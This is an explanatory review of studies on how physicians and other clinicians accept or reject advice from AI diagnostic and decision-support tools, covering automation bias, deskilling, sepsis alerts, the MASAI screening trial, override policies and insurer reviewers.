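*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answers of CORA, a language model that cites textbooks, guidelines and case reports, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA's help.

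The study's counts also imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been right even more often if they had always followed it.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Right after the physician saw CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| All decisions | 736 | 608 (82.6%) |

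Copying CORA every time would have given 644 correct answers. Compared with that, the physicians gained 31 by keeping their own correct answers when CORA was wrong. But they lost 61 by rejecting correct advice, and another six by changing their answers when they and CORA had both been right. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have reached 692, or 94%.

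The physicians got 61 decisions wrong by rejecting right advice and 17 by accepting wrong advice. They handled about 64% of each kind of case correctly, so they weren't especially stubborn. The first number is larger because there were many more cases in which only CORA was right. To match CORA's total without getting better at spotting its mistakes, they would have had to accept about 85% of its right advice.

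The physicians also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. They accepted 77% of the correct advice they needed when they saw support, compared with 34% when they saw none. But when CORA was wrong, they kept only eight of 23 correct answers if they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw none. Convincing citations seem to have made them trust CORA more, whether it was right or wrong. However, the counts for wrong advice are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random.

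### Doctors who leave good advice unused

Radiologists showed the same reluctance to rely on AI before language models were common. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without a program's predictions. The program was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same image.

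Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from many fields in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. When the person alone did better than the AI alone, the pair tended to do better than either.

Later trials with language models have mostly had the same result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A more structured arrangement helped in a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which 70 clinicians compared their diagnoses with a program's and read a summary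 of the differences. They averaged 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources, but still did not outperform the AI alone, according to a review of the trial in *AI Consilium* (2026).

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the most informative recent trial, covers treatment plans. It gave 101 US generalist physicians six cases each, based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but many barely used it, and those who did averaged fewer than two rounds of messages per case. Physicians with AI access still scored lower than the best models working alone.

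In the chat records, GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate test or treatment that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and GPT-5.4's. The physicians therefore contributed something of their own, but they lost more points by omitting GPT-5.4's suggestions.

Some of these omissions may have been sensible. The scoring key counted only medical benefit and harm to the patient, not cost. In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 urgent-care patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to a Google program before seeing a clinician, who then decided on the care. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each plan rated the program's and the clinicians' plans as similarly safe and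 appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. The clinicians had more information, though, because they had also met the patients and read the program's list of possible diagnoses. In a study like Wu's, a doctor may lose points for rightly dropping a good suggestion that the patient could never follow.

### Doctors who accept bad advice

The strongest evidence of automation bias comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

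| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers missed more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion.

Developers often propose explanations as the remedy. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested them on 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. With added images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The highlights sometimes marked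 areas unrelated to the diagnosis, but most clinicians evidently did not take this as a warning.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. All could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 14 points lower than the other after adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, this group scored about 28 points lower on the three cases with errors.

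A warning about the specific case worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians took a similar test with ChatGPT-5.1. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial had no group with error-free advice, so it doesn't show how much of the harm from wrong advice the warning prevented. The warning would also fail if all four models made the same mistake.

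In these experiments, between 30% and 50% of the later suggestions were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors do less total damage, but they also give clinicians less reason to stay alert. The effect doesn't always appear in real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from physicians whose patients had first talked to a chatbot. That is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot, although the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored it.

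### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has run two large tests of language-model advice with real patients. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide most of the care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern. A red alert opens a window that officers must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave their plan unchanged.

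One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to find a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

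In the first month, officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as officers who never saw them. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and began coaching the officers and showing each one how she compared with her peers. Unresolved alerts then fell substantially. The timing of the check also mattered. Penda had first considered checking the plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often already explained it to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

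In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI support improved patient outcomes in a randomized trial of 103 officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was lower with AI, but the result was consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes and treatment plans written with AI. Most primary care patients recover whatever their clinician does, so better plans may make little visible difference within two weeks.

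An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| Question about each alert | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Mostly or definitely: 918; neutral: 40; somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate: 42 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully: 195; partly: 573; not at all: 232 |
| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes: 284; no: 716 |

Even if the panel judged all 195 responses that fully followed an alert to be unjustified, it must have judged at least 521 of the other 805 unjustified too. The officers' most common mistake was therefore to reject good advice or use only part of it. But the panel worked from the records and could have missed a reason the officer never wrote down, such as a patient being unable to pay for another test. This trial added no incentives to follow the tool.

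### Sepsis alerts that staff discount

Rejecting a tool's advice is reasonable if the tool is usually wrong. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognize early, so many hospitals use software that warns staff about patients at risk. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model from the records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It flagged 18% of them, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A nurse who checked every flagged patient would soon learn to expect false alarms.

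Jennifer Ginestra and colleagues (2019) asked staff at a Pennsylvania hospital about a different machine-learning alert soon after it went off. Only 16% of the doctors and other prescribers found it helpful, and 9% said it had changed what they did. Many of the patients were already under treatment, so staff learned little from the warning.

Later results are better, which suggests that staff had been discounting poor alerts rather than all alerts. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a system at five US hospitals that asked clinicians to confirm or dismiss each warning. Among patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Part of that difference may arise because quick confirmation was easier for patients with clearer symptoms or on less busy wards. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence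 from a trial in Saudi Arabia, which switched on alerts in 45 hospital wards in random order. After adjustment, deaths in the hospital within 90 days fell by about 15%. Their alert used a simple rule based on vital signs, so an alert's benefit probably depends on whether it reaches staff in time for them to do something new.

### MASAI and breast cancer screening

The largest success so far comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that used AI scores to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women, half to this standard reading and half to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher scores, marks on suspicious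 areas, and they decided whether to call the woman back.

| Result | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Healthy women called back | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The AI system cut the number of readings by 44%. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results, including the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings. This rate matters most because extra cancers found at screening could include slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The difference in this rate, 0.21 per 1,000, could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did.

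MASAI compared two complete screening processes, and in neither did AI decide alone, so the trial can't show whether radiologists improved the software's results or made them worse. Much of the benefit may come from having radiologists focus on the mammograms that need their attention.

### Loss of skill

Overriding AI well depends on the clinician's own judgment, which using AI may weaken. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterward.

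The fall is large, but the study compared two three-month periods without randomization, so the patients may have differed or the doctors may have been busier. If the cause was loss of skill, doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies lost it within months.

Penda's officers, by contrast, seem to have gained skill while using AI. The share of visits with the AI tool that triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during Korom and colleagues' study, which suggests that the officers learned to avoid the problems that caused alerts. They may also have learned to write notes in a way that triggered fewer alerts. Penda's tool flags problems in a plan the officer has already made, while the colonoscopy software points to growths before the doctor has found them. That could explain the difference, but nobody appears to have compared the two approaches directly. A hospital could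 check for loss of skill by having clinicians work without AI on a random sample of cases.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

Hospitals can do more than show the advice and hope for the best. Five arrangements have at least some evidence behind them.

| Arrangement | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI second | The clinician makes a plan and AI checks it | The clinician may ignore the alert, or the AI may follow the clinician |
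| Independent first reading | The clinician and AI each record an answer before seeing the other's | It takes time and doesn't say whom to believe |
| Third reader | Another clinician decides between them | The third reader may trust colleagues more than software |
| Written reasons | The clinician must explain an override | The reasons can become a formality |
| Automatic escalation | High-risk cases or serious disagreements go to someone senior | Too many cases can overwhelm the senior staff |

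Showing the AI's opinion second keeps the clinician's first judgment independent, but her judgment may then influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes this risk in its title. The program can avoid it by reaching its own answer before it sees the clinician's. Everett and colleagues did this and found no clear difference between showing the AI's opinion before the clinician gave hers and showing it after. An independent first reading is still useful because it leaves a record of who was right, which Chanda and colleagues needed to count the two mistakes.

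In Chanda's study, the physician and CORA disagreed, with one of them right, in 219 of 736 decisions. CORA was right in 78% of these, so a third reader deciding between them would have to choose correctly more often than that to do better than following CORA. Hospitals would also have to pay for a third opinion on nearly a third of all cases.

Radiologists who settle disagreements between AI and a colleague may also favor the colleague. In a Swedish screening trial called ScreenTrustCAD, a panel of radiologists discussed every mammogram that a reader had flagged. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2025) reported that the panel called back about 14% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and about 5% of those whom only AI had flagged. Among the women called back, about 3% of those flagged by a radiologist had cancer, compared with about 22% of those flagged by AI. The panel was much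 more selective with the AI's flags, so these cancer rates don't directly compare the accuracy of AI and radiologists. But they suggest that the panel should have taken more of the AI's flags seriously. One remedy is to hide from the panel whether a radiologist or AI flagged the mammogram.

The best evidence on requiring clinicians to give written reasons comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing that didn't involve AI. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) had doctors in some US practices write a justification in the patient's record whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that didn't call for one. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% in those practices, compared with a fall from 24% to 13% in practices without any of the trial's measures. Requiring reasons for overriding an AI might reduce careless overrides, but it would also make bad advice harder to reject than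 to accept, unless clinicians sometimes had to justify agreeing.

Escalation works best when it is rare and based on the risk of harm. In the MASAI trial, only the mammograms that the AI scored as highest risk went to a second radiologist. Under the trial's plan, radiologists were to call back women in the riskiest group, roughly 1%, by default, but could override the AI if the alarm was obviously false.

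### Should hospitals limit overrides?

If a program is clearly more accurate than the clinicians who use it, letting them override it freely will harm some patients. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists learn to use predictions better, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone. In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol similarly argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists. The results from Wu and Chanda strengthen the argument. So does the models' progress since then, because the clinician is wrong in a larger share of disagreements as a program improves.

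Opponents of limiting overrides can answer that "more accurate" usually means more accurate on the cases in a study. Exam questions contain everything needed to answer them, while a real patient may have a decisive condition that the program doesn't take into account, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Programs also get worse when the patients or the records change, and clinicians who can't override them will take longer to find this out. The patient must consent to treatment whatever the software recommends. Opponents can also argue that clinicians, who may be liable for the result, should not have to carry out a plan they have good reason to think is dangerous.

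The reply is convincing for most bedside decisions, but weaker for narrow tasks that doctors repeat thousands of times with results they can check. For these tasks, a hospital could restrict overrides in the more dangerous direction. A radiologist might be free to call back a woman with a low AI score, but need a colleague's agreement to dismiss a very high one. The hospital should first show that its own clinicians' overrides in that direction do more harm than good, and keep checking. MASAI's rule for the highest-risk mammograms came close to this, although the trial did not test the rule separately.

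### What applies to an insurer's reviewer

No published trial appears to have tested AI advice on insurers' medical directors. The experiments with written cases resemble their work more than bedside doctors' work in one respect, because medical directors also work from a file, so the findings on wrong advice probably carry over. A medical director may accept a mistaken summary because it cites page numbers, just as the dermatology physicians trusted answers with convincing sources. General training and explanations are unlikely to be enough. Warnings about the specific case might help, and having reviewers first read the file independently would at least show how often the software changes their minds.

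The findings on rejected advice are a poor guide to how medical directors at insurers will respond to AI. Doctors in the experiments had little to lose by ignoring the AI and were used to relying on their own judgment. A medical director works for the company that chose the software and may have only minutes for each file. Accepting a suggested denial also saves the insurer money. Medical directors could therefore defer to the software much more than Penda's officers did. When the software suggests approval, overriding it saves the insurer money, so insurers should measure overrides of approvals and denials separately.

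MASAI's success doesn't transfer to insurers either. In screening, a high score leads to a closer look, and a false alarm usually means an extra visit and some worry for the woman, whereas a doubtful score at an insurer can lead to the loss of care. The Swedish researchers could also count the cancers that appeared later, while an insurer's medical director rarely learns what happened to the patient. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight that detects a system's errors from the harder goal of having a person and a system together outperform either alone. Someone reviewing a denial mainly has to detect errors, and an insurer can test whether reviewers do so even if the harder goal hasn't been met.

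For insurers, the case for limiting overrides applies only to denials. A medical director should stay free to approve care that the software would refuse, because he may find a fact in the notes that it missed, and Medicare's rules don't let an insurer end a stay based on a forecast alone. An insurer could reasonably require a second opinion before the director refuses care that the software would approve.

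Performance measures can also push staff to follow the software. Penda told its officers how often they left red alerts unresolved, and naviHealth reportedly told its coordinators how far patients' stays departed from the forecast. Penda first checked whether its alerts were good, and an officer who heeded one usually gave the patient more thorough care. naviHealth has not published a comparable check of its forecasts, and a coordinator could meet the reported target by ending a stay that the patient still needed.
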